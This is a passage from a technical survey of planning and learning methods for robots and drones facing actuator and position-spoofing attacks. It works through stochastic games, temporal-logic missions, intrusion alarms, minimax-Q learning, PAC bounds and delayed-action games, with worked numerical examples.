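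Once the program has found the accepting states, the mission reduces to reaching one of them. Value iteration computes the worst-case probability of doing so. It starts by giving accepting states the value 1 and all others 0. It then repeatedly updates every other state using the equation for simultaneous games, where s now stands for a whole product state. Each update solves a small one-step game, which a linear program can do. The values never decrease and cannot exceed 1, so they converge.

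For the corridor with the parcel on board, the update is V ← 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × V + 0.1 × 0, because the attacker does best by always attacking. The updates for the other two states on the robot's path follow in the same way.

| Round | Corridor, has parcel | Pickup point, has parcel | Corridor, no parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.780 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.834 | 0.780 | 0.360 |
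| 4 | 0.850 | 0.834 | 0.576 |
| 5 | 0.855 | 0.850 | 0.673 |
| Limit | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.735 |

The robot starts in the corridor without a parcel, so its worst-case success probability is 0.735. Each of its two journeys out of the corridor succeeds with probability 0.6/0.7, or 0.857, and 0.857² is 0.735.

Niu and Clark stop the calculation when no value changes by more than a small threshold. Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025) point out in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* that the answer can then be arbitrarily wrong. Suppose a blocked robot gets free with probability 0.001 at each step and faces no other danger. It will eventually get free, so the true value is 1. But the first round raises the value only from 0 to 0.001, and a program with a threshold of 0.01 would stop there. The calculation approaches the true value from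 below, so it doesn't overstate what the best policy can achieve, but it can still rank a slow, safe route below a fast, risky one.

Grobelna and colleagues solve this by also computing an upper bound and stopping when the two bounds are close. This is difficult because an upper bound can get stuck. If two states lead to each other and both start at 1, each can keep the other's value at 1 forever. Two earlier published stopping rules contained errors, and Grobelna and colleagues' rule is the first that works for simultaneous games.

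They also show that an optimal policy may not exist. In their example, a player wants to get home without being hit by an opponent who has one snowball. If the player runs with a small probability ε in each round, the chance of getting home is 1 − ε. A smaller ε is always better, but at ε = 0 the player hides forever and never gets home. A planner for a game like this can only produce a nearly optimal policy.

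In Niu and Clark's drone test, the program took 890 seconds to estimate the transition probabilities and only 45 to compute the policy.

### When no policy can rule out a violation

The delivery robot's success probability of 0.735 is for one delivery. If it had to make deliveries for ever, it would cross the corridor twice for each one. The worst-case chance of completing ten deliveries without a fall is about 0.05, and the chance of never falling is 0. Every policy scores 0 on this mission, so maximising the worst-case probability does not favour a careful policy over a reckless one.

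Niu and Clark's second problem deals with this case. They split the mission into a task, such as the patrol, and a safety rule of the form "always avoid", which the vehicle may break for a penalty. The planner first maximises the worst-case probability of carrying out the task, then looks among the policies that achieve this for the one with the lowest average violation penalty per cycle. A cycle ends each time the vehicle completes a round of the task. Averaging over cycles is better than averaging over time, because a vehicle could lower its violations per hour by sitting still in a safe place.

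Suppose the corridor had a restricted area beside it instead of a stairwell, and the robot could drive back out. Each crossing takes 1/0.6 attempts on average, and each attempt has a 0.1 chance of a violation, so the robot averages 0.17 violations per crossing and 0.33 per delivery. If a second corridor cut the chance to 0.02 per attempt, the average would fall to 0.07 per delivery. The robot has zero chance of avoiding violations forever in either corridor, but the planner can now distinguish the corridors by their average violations per delivery.

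The vehicle follows the policy from value iteration until it reaches an accepting state, then switches to one that keeps the cost per cycle low. The program finds this second policy by policy iteration. Starting with arbitrary policies for both sides, it solves a set of linear equations to get their long-run cost, then improves the vehicle's policy against the most harmful response. It repeats these two steps until the policy stops improving.

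In Niu and Clark's patrol example, the safety rule is to avoid obstacles, and each violation adds a penalty of 20. The calculation assumes that the drone continues after hitting an obstacle. Counting violations makes more sense for rules that a vehicle can break and survive, such as staying within lane markings or out of closed airspace.

A designer may prefer to give up part of the task instead. In *Minimum Violation Control Synthesis on Cyber-Physical Systems under Attacks*, Niu, Fu and Clark (2018) let the user rank the tasks, and their planner completes the most important ones even if it must give up the rest.

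### Adding the alarm

None of this gives the attacker a reason to hide. In their 2020 study of the patrolling robot, Bozkurt and colleagues add one by changing what counts as a win for the vehicle:

win = detected ∨ task

The vehicle wins if the detector catches the attacker or if the vehicle completes its task. The attacker therefore wins only if the task fails and the attack goes undetected, which is what a stealthy attacker wants. Since one side wins exactly when the other loses, the planner can use the same max-min calculation as before. The model assumes that a caught attacker can do no more harm.

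"Detected" needs its own formula, which uses two labels, anomaly and attack. An anomaly is a move in a direction the planner did not command, and the vehicle can always see it. An attack is the replacement of the planner's command with another, which the vehicle can see only during a close inspection. Either can occur without the other. For example, if the planner orders north and the attacker substitutes east, the vehicle may slip and go north anyway, so there is an attack but no anomaly.

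A window-based alarm goes off when anomalies come close together:

alarm = ◇(anomaly ∧ ○◇≤m anomaly)

Here ◇≤m means "now or within the next m steps". The printed definition leaves out "now", but the robot experiments make sense only if it is included. The alarm therefore goes off when a second anomaly follows the first within m + 1 steps. With m = 0, the two anomalies must be consecutive. To require three anomalies, a designer can nest another copy of the condition inside the formula.

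The alarm starts a high-alert period, in which the vehicle inspects its own commands closely and notices any attack within n + 1 steps. Adding this gives the full detection formula:

detected = ◇(anomaly ∧ ○◇≤m(anomaly ∧ ○◇≤n attack))

The robot experiments use m = 0 and n = 1, so two anomalies in a row put the robot on high alert for the next two steps.

The planner turns the combined formula into an automaton and builds the product game as before, except that each product state now includes the alarm's status. This makes the game only slightly larger, because a finite stretch of behaviour is always enough to determine whether the detector has caught an attack.

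### An attacker who accepts detection

If the attacker pushes the vehicle into a danger zone during high alert, the vehicle fails its mission, but the formula still counts this as a win because the detector catches the attack. The planner would then treat high alert as complete protection, since no attacker in this model would choose to be caught.

Bozkurt and colleagues close the loophole by replacing "attack" in the detection formula with

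attack ∧ ○◇attack

Detection now counts as a win for the vehicle only if the attacker strikes during high alert and then strikes again at any later time. An attacker who strikes once and stops has not lost, so the vehicle still has to complete its task. Bozkurt and colleagues treat stopping after a detected attack as equivalent to being eliminated. The formula doesn't need a rule for removing the attacker from the game, because the attacker would lose by striking again.

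The amendment changes the plan in the second experiment, in which a robot must visit four cells in order and keep out of a danger zone. As in the patrol, each move goes in the commanded direction with probability 0.8. On one side of the grid, the robot has to pass a place with only two cells between it and the danger zone. Three pushes in a row move it into the zone with probability 0.8³, or 0.512. The first two pushes set off the alarm, and the detector detects the third, but by then the robot is in the danger zone and the mission has failed. The original formula would have counted the third push as a win for the robot, so the planner would have rated this place much safer than it is.

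When the alert level is high, the attacker in this experiment acts in only five cells. Four of them border the danger zone, so a single push there is likely to end the mission. In the fifth, the robot is about to finish, so the attacker has nothing to lose by trying.

The amended formula still assumes that the attacks end once the detector catches one. It also specifies little about how the vehicle should recover. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) treats that problem separately, with a recovery strategy for each state in which detection can happen.

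### Why the planner may look for false alarms

Chance alone will set off a window-based alarm sooner or later. Bozkurt and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes an unintended move with probability 0.1 and an alarm that goes off at two or more such moves within four steps. When nobody is attacking, the probability that a given four-step window triggers the alarm is

1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 1 − 0.6561 − 0.2916 = 0.0523

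It might seem that the average wait for a false alarm is 1/0.0523, or about 19 steps. That is too short, because neighbouring windows share three of their four steps and often trigger together. The gaps between anomalies give the right answer. The first anomaly takes 10 steps on average. Each later one sets off the alarm if it comes within three steps of the one before, which has probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. It therefore takes 1/0.271, or 3.7, further anomalies on average, and these are 10 steps apart on average. The expected wait is

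10 + 10/(1 − 0.9³) = 46.9

or about 47 steps. False alarms are more frequent in the grid experiments, where a robot slips with probability 0.2 and two slips in a row trigger the alarm. The same method gives 5 + 5/0.2 = 30 steps.

The formula also requires an attack during high alert, because if an alarm alone counted as detection, the vehicle could win any endless mission by waiting for one. But the planner can still benefit from false alarms, because the attacker can strike at most once during high alert and the objective does not penalize the inspection, which in practice would take considerable time and effort.

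Suppose a robot has to take two steps through a passage where two pushes would ruin its mission. It can loiter nearby until it slips twice in a row, and then go through while on high alert. The wait is about 30 steps on average, but a planner that maximises only the probability of success would rate a wait of 3,000 steps just as highly. For the same reason, it may steer the robot towards slippery floors, where false alarms are more likely.

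To remedy this, Bozkurt and colleagues propose lowering the discount factor γ, so that a success t steps later is worth only γᵗ as much. With γ at 0.9, a 30-step wait would cut the value of success to about 4% of what it was, and hardly any false alarm would be worth waiting for. Their experiments used 0.999, which leaves about 97%, so the planner still gains by waiting if a false alarm would raise its chance of success by much more than 3%.

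Lowering γ further has two drawbacks. It penalises every delay, including long detours the robot takes to stay safe, and the proof that their learning method finds the best worst-case policy holds only when γ is close enough to 1. They say only that a smaller γ "mitigates" the problem and do not report whether their trained robots went looking for false alarms. A more direct solution would be to penalise the vehicle for each inspection, much as Niu and Clark do for each safety violation.

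Another option is to leave the alarm out of the objective and put a price on being detectable. Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, have the controller minimise, and the attacker maximise,

expected cost of the trip − λD

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the disturbances under attack differ from natural ones, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. When D is small, no detector can do much better than one that never raises an alarm, whose probabilities of a false alarm and of missing the attack add up to 1. For any detector, that sum is at least 1 − √(D/2), so it is at least 0.9 when D is 0.02.

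This objective has no high-alert period for the planner to exploit. Patil and colleagues tested it in simulations of a wheeled robot and of cruise control. But the objective requires a running cost instead of a mission formula, so a designer would need another way to express an order of visits or a rule that the vehicle must never break.

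## Learning the plan when the environment is unknown

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities. Niu and Clark could estimate theirs because they had the drone's equations of motion, but many vehicles operate in environments for which nobody has such equations. Model-free reinforcement learning needs neither the equations nor the probabilities. A vehicle and a simulated attacker play the product game repeatedly, and the program updates a table of scores after every move. Once the scores converge, the planner takes the action with the best score in each state.

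### One update of the score table

The table has an entry Q(s, a) for each product state s and action a. It estimates the return the vehicle can expect if it takes a in s and both sides play well from then on. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an update rule for two opponents, which researchers now call minimax-Q, and demonstrated it on a game in which the best policy is random. In a turn-based game the rule is simpler, because neither side needs to randomise:

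Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [R(s) + Γ(s) V(s′)]

R(s) is the reward in state s, Γ(s) is the discount there, and s′ is the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one trial moves the entry. V(s′) is the largest entry for s′ if the planner chooses there, and the smallest if the attacker does. The update does not use the transition probabilities. Common outcomes change the entry more often than rare ones, so repeated trials give each outcome the right weight in the average.

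Suppose the delivery robot is in the corridor with its parcel, and the planner orders it east. The entry for this choice is 0.90. The attacker moves next, with entries of 0.95 for leaving the command alone and 0.80 for attacking. If α is 0.5, the discount is 0.999 and there is no reward, the new entry is

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.999 × 0.80) = 0.85

The program uses 0.80 even if the simulated attacker then leaves the command alone. Using the larger number would raise the entry to 0.92, which would be correct if the vehicle took both turns.

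Suppose the attacker attacks and the robot falls down the stairs, where the value is 0. The attacker's entry for attacking drops from 0.80 to 0.40. This is too low, since only one attacked move in ten ends in a fall. Later trials will raise it again. With a learning rate α of 0.05, the same fall would lower the entry only to 0.76. The learning rate therefore has to shrink during training, fast enough that single accidents stop changing the entries much, but slowly enough that the program can correct its early mistakes.

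The guarantee that the entries converge also requires both sides to try every action in every state infinitely often. Bozkurt and colleagues have each side choose at random with probability ε and take its best-scoring action otherwise. In their security experiments, ε and the learning rate α both started at 0.5 and fell slowly to 0.05. The scores keep fluctuating when α stays at 0.05, so the convergence proof does not strictly cover these runs.

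### Turning a mission into rewards

Unlike a delivery, a patrol has no final moment at which the program can give a reward. A fixed reward for each visit to the depot would favour frequent visits over reliable ones.

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives*, solve this problem for missions whose Rabin automaton has one accepting pair (C, B). To succeed, the vehicle must visit B infinitely often and C only finitely often. They give the vehicle a small reward in B and use a different discount factor in each kind of state.

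| State | Reward | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| In B | 1 − γ_B = 0.0001 | γ_B = 0.9999 |
| In C | 0 | γ_C = 0.99 |
| Any other | 0 | γ = 0.999999 |

A vehicle that stays in B forever collects a total reward of 0.0001 × (1 + 0.9999 + 0.9999² + …) = 1. A step in an ordinary state hardly reduces the value of later rewards. A step in C reduces it a hundred times as much as a step in B, so a vehicle that keeps returning to C collects almost nothing.

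Ideally, every run that satisfies the mission would have a return of 1 and every other run a return of 0. The next table shows how close the construction's returns are to these values for four kinds of endless behaviour, starting from a visit to B. The last column uses discounts closer to 1 (γ_C = 0.999, γ_B = 0.999999 and γ = 0.999999999).

| Behaviour | Mission | Return with the discounts above | Return with discounts nearer to 1 |
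|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in B | Satisfied | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Visits B every 10 steps | Satisfied | 0.917 | 0.991 |
| Visits B every 100 steps | Satisfied | 0.503 | 0.910 |
| Alternates between B and C | Failed | 0.010 | 0.001 |

With the first set of discounts, the learner can choose the wrong policy. Suppose one route visits the depot every 100 steps and never fails, while another visits it every 10 steps but has a 40% chance of ending in the stairwell before the patrol begins. The safe route is worth 0.503 and the risky one 0.6 × 0.917 = 0.550, so the learner chooses the risky one. With discounts nearer to 1, the values are 0.910 and 0.595, so it chooses the safe one.

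The proof follows the same reasoning. Once both sides have fixed their policies, the vehicle eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. As the discounts approach 1, the return from that group approaches 1 if the group contains a B state and no C state, and 0 otherwise. The expected return therefore approaches the probability of satisfying the mission. Each side has only finitely many policies worth considering, so once the discounts pass some threshold below 1, the policy with the best worst-case return also has the best worst-case probability of success. Above that threshold, minimax-Q converges to an optimal policy. The designer cannot calculate the threshold in advance because it depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

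A discount very close to 1 makes learning very slow. For example, if the robot never leaves a B cell whose true value is 1 and whose entry Q starts at 0, each update raises the entry by α × 0.0001 × (1 − Q). At α = 0.05, the entry takes about 139,000 updates to reach 0.5, and with the discounts even closer to 1 it takes a hundred times as many. Bozkurt and colleagues recommend starting with a smaller γ and raising it slowly until the policy is satisfactory.

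### Missions with more than one accepting pair

Many common robot tasks need only one accepting pair, but a mission such as "keep visiting both patrol points, and eventually stay in region d or in region e" needs two. For such missions, Bozkurt and colleagues make one copy of the game for each pair and let the planner switch between copies. Every switch passes through a state in C, so a planner that keeps switching forever fails. The number of states grows only linearly with the number of pairs.

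However, the guarantee is weaker. The learned policy's success probability is at least the highest probability with which the vehicle can, in the worst case, reach a state from which it is certain to satisfy one particular pair. This bound can be far below the true success probability. Suppose a robot keeps returning to a junction where the attacker decides whether it goes next to the loading dock or to the charger. The mission succeeds if the robot keeps visiting the dock forever, or if it eventually stops visiting the dock and keeps visiting the charger forever. One of the two always happens, so the true success probability is 1. But the attacker can defeat the first pair by always choosing the charger and the second by always choosing the dock, so the robot is never certain of satisfying either pair on its own, and the guarantee is 0.

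The method still produced sensible policies in two tests on 5 × 5 grids. In the first, an opponent could make the robot slip to a chosen side with probability 0.1. After 128,000 training episodes, the robot patrolled only between points where no slip could carry it out of the safe area. In the second, a pursuer with the same abilities as the robot moved around the grid, and crossing between the top and bottom of the map carried at least a 20% risk of getting stuck permanently. After 512,000 episodes, the robot had learned to stay where it was until the pursuer entered its zone, because the pursuer might get stuck on the way.

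### A method for any LTL mission

In a 2021 study, Bozkurt and colleagues removed the limit on pairs by using a parity automaton, which gives every step a whole number called a colour. A run succeeds if the largest colour that occurs infinitely often is odd. Software can translate any LTL formula into such an automaton. With κ colours, the discount in a state of colour c is 1 − ε^(κ − c). The reward is ε^(κ − c) if c is odd and 0 if it is even. Here ε is a small constant, not the rate of random moves as before.

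For the patrol with one accepting pair, C gets colour 2, B gets colour 1 and everything else gets colour 0. With ε = 0.01, the rewards and discounts are those in the first table. For the robot at the junction, the dock and the charger can both have odd colours, so the expected return approaches 1, the correct value. Minimax-Q converges to the best worst-case policy for every LTL mission if ε is small enough.

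More colours make the discounts and rewards more extreme. With seven colours and ε = 0.01, the discount for colour 0 is 1 − 10⁻¹⁴, and learning almost stops. To avoid this, the program starts as if there were only one colour. When it meets a colour too high for its current level, it moves up with a small probability, 0.1 in the experiments, to a level that includes that colour. A colour that the robot meets only a few times may never trigger the move, but one that keeps recurring eventually will. For a mission that the robot can complete using colour 1 in a five-colour automaton, the reward per visit is 0.01 at the second level, a million times larger than the 10⁻⁸ that the full method gives.

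Bozkurt and colleagues tested this on three small maps. The robot always had to avoid a danger zone. It also had to either stay in a workspace while repeatedly visiting a charger and a second location, or settle at a charger. On the second map, where colour 1 was enough, the version without levels took at least 100 million steps to converge. A method Hahn and colleagues published in 2020 did not converge within a billion steps, because the chance of receiving any reward was 10⁻⁸. The version with levels learned much faster on this map and on the third, which was harder. A shortcut that commits to a single odd colour was faster still on the second map but failed on the third, where the robot needed two colours.

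In these tests, Bozkurt and colleagues also used PRISM, a program that calculates exact probabilities from a known model, to compute each trained policy's worst-case success probability. Learning alone cannot provide this check, which was possible here because they had written the simulated world themselves.

They also trained a simulated robot arm with seven joints to keep touching two targets while avoiding an obstacle. The arm's positions are continuous, so they replaced the table with a neural network. The arm was close to optimal after about 1.4 million steps, but its opponent was weak, moving only once per episode to place the obstacle in one of five random positions.

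### What the robots learned in the security experiments

Bozkurt and colleagues used the one-pair method for the two missions with an intrusion detector, the patrol and the sequence of four cells beside a danger zone. On their 7 × 9 grid, a move goes in the ordered direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. The 63 cells, the planner's four commands and the attacker's four replacements give 1,323 game states, counting the planner's turns, the attacker's turns and the chance moves, and the automaton multiplies that number.

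Each robot trained with γ = 0.999 for 512,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, starting every episode in a random state. A real robot taking one step per second would need 16 years to complete those 512 million steps.

The patrolling robot is right to avoid the short path, where two pushes succeed with probability 0.64, because the patrol never ends. Even if the risk were only 1% per crossing, the robot would keep leaving the safe region forever, and its chance of eventually staying inside would be 0. A detour of any length is better as long as the attacker cannot force the robot out.

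The learned attacker held back its two pushes on the early part of the robot's path. It was more active in other parts of the grid, where it forced the robot out of the safe region or kept it from reaching its next patrol point.

In the sequence mission, the robot's estimated chance of success was very low beside the danger zone and generally fell with distance from the final goal. It was also much lower on the right side of the grid than on the left, because a robot starting on the right must pass within three pushes of the danger zone. After a single anomaly, the attacker remained passive in the upper right corner, where the robot still had a long way to go and the attacker would have better chances later.

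These results show that the learner can learn to play both sides of a fairly subtle contest by trial and error, but not how much the vehicle gains. Bozkurt and colleagues did not compare the trained robots with a standard stochastic planner, and the success probabilities are the learner's own estimates, with no exact check like the one in the parity study.

### How many trials are enough?

Convergence is guaranteed only with unlimited training. Designers have to stop training at some point, so they would prefer a guarantee that, after a given number of trials, the policy is within some error of the best with a given probability. Such guarantees are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

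*Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) presents an algorithm that, with high probability, learns a near-optimal policy for a vehicle without an attacker. The algorithm keeps a model of the Markov decision process (MDP), combines it with the mission automaton, and updates the policy as it observes more transitions. The number of observations it needs grows polynomially with the size of the MDP, the size of the automaton, the time horizon and the precision required.

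Without a time horizon, no such guarantee is possible in general, even for an MDP. For example, a robot that keeps trying a jammed door is certain to get through eventually if the door opens once in a billion attempts, but not if it never opens. No fixed number of trials can distinguish these two cases for every possible door. The designer therefore has to supply extra knowledge, such as which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any of them can have.

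*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) uses a limit L on how long success takes. Whatever the attacker's policy, the vehicle must have a best response that reaches its goal within L steps on average, counting only the runs that reach it. One example in the paper shows why the limit matters. The attacker can either let the vehicle try for its goal, which works with probability 0.8, or hold it in place, where it gets free and reaches the goal with probability 0.001 at each step. Holding is the worse choice for the attacker, because the vehicle always gets free eventually. But the vehicle gets free within 100 steps only about 10% of the time, so a learner that used 100-step runs would wrongly rate holding as the attacker's better choice. A uniform discount of 0.999 leads to the same mistake, because it makes the held vehicle's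 chance of success look like 0.5.

The number of trials they need is polynomial, growing with the cube of the number of states, the seventh power of L and the tenth power of 1/error. Halving the error therefore takes about a thousand times as many trials. For 63 states, four actions, L = 20 and an error of 0.1, the product is about 10²⁵, before constants. The robots in the security experiments trained for about 5 × 10⁸ steps. The bound proves that a finite amount of data is enough, but it is far too large to use as a training budget. It also covers only missions that end when the vehicle reaches a target.

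Methods that learn a model can need less data in practice than model-free ones. In the coin game of Ružejnikov and Guy, the planner that had to learn its transition probabilities outperformed two model-free learners over 40,000 episodes. Its advantage was larger over the learner that tracked its rival's actions, whose table was bigger and took longer to fill. However, a full model needs more memory than a model-free table because it stores a count for every combination of state, both sides' actions and next state, while the table has no entries for next states.

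*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the model-free learner and adds statistical checks after learning. It uses a finite number of samples to compute confidence bounds on whether a policy satisfies its temporal-logic requirement, and checks approximately whether any agent could do better by changing its policy. Each agent has its own mission, so the method could model an attacker who wants to steal a drone's cargo and doesn't care whether the drone gets home. Convergence is guaranteed only under certain conditions, and the tests covered eight games.

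### What the learner still has to know

In this research, "unknown" means that the learning program receives neither the transition probabilities nor a list of which states lead to which. It still needs a good deal of other information during training:

- the vehicle's true state at every step
- the labels on the map, such as "depot" or "danger zone"
- the direction in which each command should move the vehicle, so that it can recognise an anomaly
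- a simulated attacker with a complete list of possible moves
- during high alert, a reliable label on every command that the attacker replaced

In the grid experiments, the designers also knew the probabilities, because they had written 0.8 and 0.1 into the simulator, so they could have computed the policy directly. Model-free learning is more useful when a simulator can easily produce samples but its probabilities are hard to extract, as with the robot arm. Even then, the learned policy suits the simulator and may not suit the real world. If pushes worked with probability 0.9 on the real floor instead of 0.8, three in a row would succeed 73% of the time instead of 51%, and a place the planner considered acceptable might not be.

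Training against a real attacker would not solve this. Asadi and colleagues show that learning with a PAC guarantee is impossible if the opponent is already hostile during training. An opponent with one harmless move can play it every time, so the vehicle always succeeds and learns nothing about the opponent's harmful moves. Their method requires both sides to learn the game together, which a simulated attacker will do but a real one has no reason to do. The two sides need not share information or use the same algorithm.

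The planner's guarantee therefore holds only against the attacker that the designer simulated. A weaker attacker can do no more harm, but one with different powers can take the vehicle into situations for which the table has no useful scores. Suppose the robot learned to pass two cells from a danger zone because an attacker would need two pushes to get it there. If the real attacker can make a single command move the robot two cells, one push is enough. That push succeeds with probability 0.8 and causes only one anomaly, which is too few to trigger the alarm.

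The last item on the list also affects the vehicle in operation. The planner's policy doesn't depend on the attack labels until the alarm goes off. In training, the inspection catches every attack. If the real inspection misses one in five, an attacker will strike during high alert in places where the simulated attacker did not. If the attacker falsifies the vehicle's position, the first item fails too, and the planner looks up its action in the wrong row of the table.

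### Why a real vehicle cannot learn this way

Letting the vehicle learn on the road to close the gap would be risky, because minimax-Q needs to try every action in every state infinitely often, including driving into the stairwell. When ε is 0.5 and there are four commands, a robot beside the stairwell has a one in eight chance at each step of randomly choosing the command that sends it down the stairs. Even when ε has fallen to 0.05, the chance of this happening at least once in a hundred steps beside the stairwell is 72%. In training, the simulated attacker's pushes add to the risk from these random commands.

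Klima and colleagues' method doesn't require attacks during training. Their learner uses the blend of best and worst next actions described earlier, taking the worst action from the vehicle's own table. For example, if the best action in the next state is worth −10, the worst is worth −110 and the assumed attack probability is 0.1, the learner values that state at 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−110) = −20. The possibility of an attack therefore lowers the state's value even if the vehicle has never been attacked there. They proved that the scores converge for any fixed attack probability. In simulated grids with a cliff or puddles, their methods did better than standard ones over the first 100 episodes, especially when attacks took place during training.

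One of the two versions also accounts for the vehicle's own exploration. It uses the average over the actions the vehicle actually takes, including random ones, instead of the best next action. A cell next to a cliff therefore gets a lower score while the vehicle is still exploring, but this doesn't stop the random actions. The simulated robots still acted at random one time in ten, and each fall off the cliff lost them 100 points and sent them back to the start.

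A safety filter, which replaces a dangerous command with a safe one, could prevent many of these falls. It would also prevent some of the trials that the convergence proof requires, so the planner could learn at most the best policy that the filter allows. A filter that checks the planner's output can stop the planner's own dangerous trials, but it can't stop an attacker from changing commands between the check and the motors.

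## Planning when reported positions may be false

The policies described so far need the vehicle's true state, which a spoofed satellite receiver no longer provides.

*Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games* (Elfar, Wang and Pajic, 2019) describes a drone whose policy orders a move one cell north. A spoofer shifts the drone's reported position, and the autopilot steers north-east to correct an error that does not exist. The drone is now in the north-east cell, but its reported position is the north cell. If the policy's next move is east and a hazard lies two cells east of the reported position, the drone flies into the hazard while its map shows it one cell short.

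To avoid detection, the spoofer in their model shifts each move by at most one compass direction, so a vehicle ordered to fly north goes north-west, north or north-east. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) points out that such small errors look like the slow drift that satellite positions show anyway.

### How a belief set grows

The drone can narrow its position to three cells but no further. These cells form its belief set, which contains every possible true state consistent with what the drone has done and observed. After a move, the planner updates the set by finding every cell the move could have led to from any cell in it, then removing those that conflict with new evidence.

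Let the drone start at (0, 0), with the first number counting cells east and the second counting cells north.

| Moves ordered | Where the drone may be | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1 |
| North | (−1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 3 |
| North, north | (−2, 2), (−1, 2), (0, 2), (1, 2), (2, 2) | 5 |
| North, east | Any cell from 0 to 2 east and 0 to 2 north | 9 |

After two moves north there are nine possible paths, but many end in the same cell, so the set has only five members. If the second move is east instead, the set becomes a square block of nine cells, because the spoofer can bend an eastward move towards the north or the south, at right angles to the first error.

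The drone has to use the same command in every cell of the set, and a plan is safe only if that command is safe in all of them. In a passage three cells wide, the first move north is therefore safe but the second is not.

Evidence that the spoofer can't falsify shrinks the belief set. If the drone's camera shows a river below, the planner can remove every cell without a river, and a complete position fix leaves a single cell. Mission progress can also become uncertain. When the belief set includes both the customer's door and the house next door, the planner can't determine whether the drone has delivered the parcel, so it has to track pairs of position and progress.

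### Why hidden information makes planning hard

The standard model for imperfect sensors is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It gives each true state a fixed probability of producing each reading, which lets the planner work out how likely each state is. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) explains that this model doesn't fit an attack on the sensors, because the probability of a reading then depends on the attacker's policy, which the planner doesn't know.

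Planning with a hidden state is hard even without an attacker. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*, note that when both players see the true state, an algorithm can always determine whether some policy reaches a target with probability at least 1/2. When the state is hidden, this question is undecidable even for a single player, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

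A finite map has finitely many belief sets, but the number can be very large (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for a map of 64 cells), and a set leaves out how likely each of its members is. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two states stay possible for as long as the same signal keeps arriving. Each repetition halves the probability of the bad state, so after ten it is about one in a thousand. A policy based only on the belief set can't distinguish the tenth repetition from the first, even though acting is fairly safe by the tenth.

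Belly and colleagues prove that if every transition has some chance of revealing the new state, belief sets are enough to decide whether a lone vehicle can complete its mission with probability 1. This no longer holds against an opponent, and the problem is again undecidable for some missions. They cite a 2017 result by Berwanger and Mathew that covers opponents, but it requires the state to be fully revealed within a fixed number of steps, which can't be guaranteed for a drone whose position checks sometimes fail.

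Kaplowitz and colleagues accept an approximate answer instead. In their model, the attacker knows the true state and can report any state close enough to it, and both sides may remember everything they have seen. They tested the method on twelve steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. The player's expected score was 0.857 with no attacker, 0.759 when both sides ignored the past, and 0.817 when both remembered it. Memory recovered about 60% of the loss because the player could notice when a sequence of readings didn't make sense.

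Memory doesn't always help the player. In a small game built to check the method, the player's value fell from 0.25 to 0 when both sides could remember, because the attacker could use the past too.

The attack also had no effect on Freeway at first, because on the default settings the best policy was a fixed sequence of moves that ignored the screen. Kaplowitz and colleagues had to make the starting position uncertain before false images made a difference. A vehicle that can safely cover a stretch of road without using its sensors is immune to false readings there, but few roads are that predictable.

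The drawback is computing time, which rises steeply as the program plans further ahead. On randomly generated games, it took 1.5 seconds to plan six steps, 52 seconds for eight and 2,200 seconds for ten. Freeway took only two seconds because many of its states behave identically and the program could merge them.

### Letting the attacker move last

Elfar and colleagues avoid hidden information by changing the order of play. They start from a hidden-information game, in which the attacker sees the drone's true position and the drone doesn't. They convert it into what they call a delayed-action game:

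1. The drone orders several moves in a row, and the planner stores them in a list.
2. The drone asks for a position check.
3. The attacker now goes through the list and chooses how to bend each move.
4. The check succeeds with a probability that depends on both the believed and the true position.

If the check succeeds, the drone learns where it is and the list resets to empty. If the check fails, the planner discards the attacker's choices, and the drone adds more moves to the list before trying again.

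The drone chooses its moves before the attacker acts, so no attack is hidden from it at that point. The state contains only the last confirmed position, the believed position and the list of moves, all of which the drone knows. The problem is therefore a turn-based game with full information, which existing solvers can handle. Elfar and colleagues used PRISM-games.

The order of moves can be changed because the drone's orders affect where it believes it is, while the attacker's choices affect where it really is. If the drone orders two moves north, it believes it is at (0, 2). An attacker who diverts both moves north-east puts it at (2, 2), whether the attacker acts after each order or after both. Elfar and colleagues prove that every course of play between two moments of full knowledge has a counterpart in the new game that leads to the same position with the same probability.

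After each order, the planner works out which cells the attacker could have put the drone in by then and checks all of them for hazards. It checks after every order because a drone that hits a mast on its second move has crashed, even if a later move would have brought it back to safety.

The conversion makes the attacker somewhat stronger than a real one. The attacker sees the whole list before choosing the first push, so the drone gains nothing by turning at random, as in other turn-based games. The attacker can also choose all its pushes again after a failed check, so it can make the first check fail on one path and the second on another, although a real drone could have flown only one of them. Elfar and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting plans are conservative and that in some systems the planner may find no acceptable plan.

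### Scheduling position checks

In one case study, a simulated drone had to reach a target on an 8 × 8 map with hazard zones. A human operator could check the drone's position by comparing its camera feed with the map, and the planner chose the route and when to request these checks.

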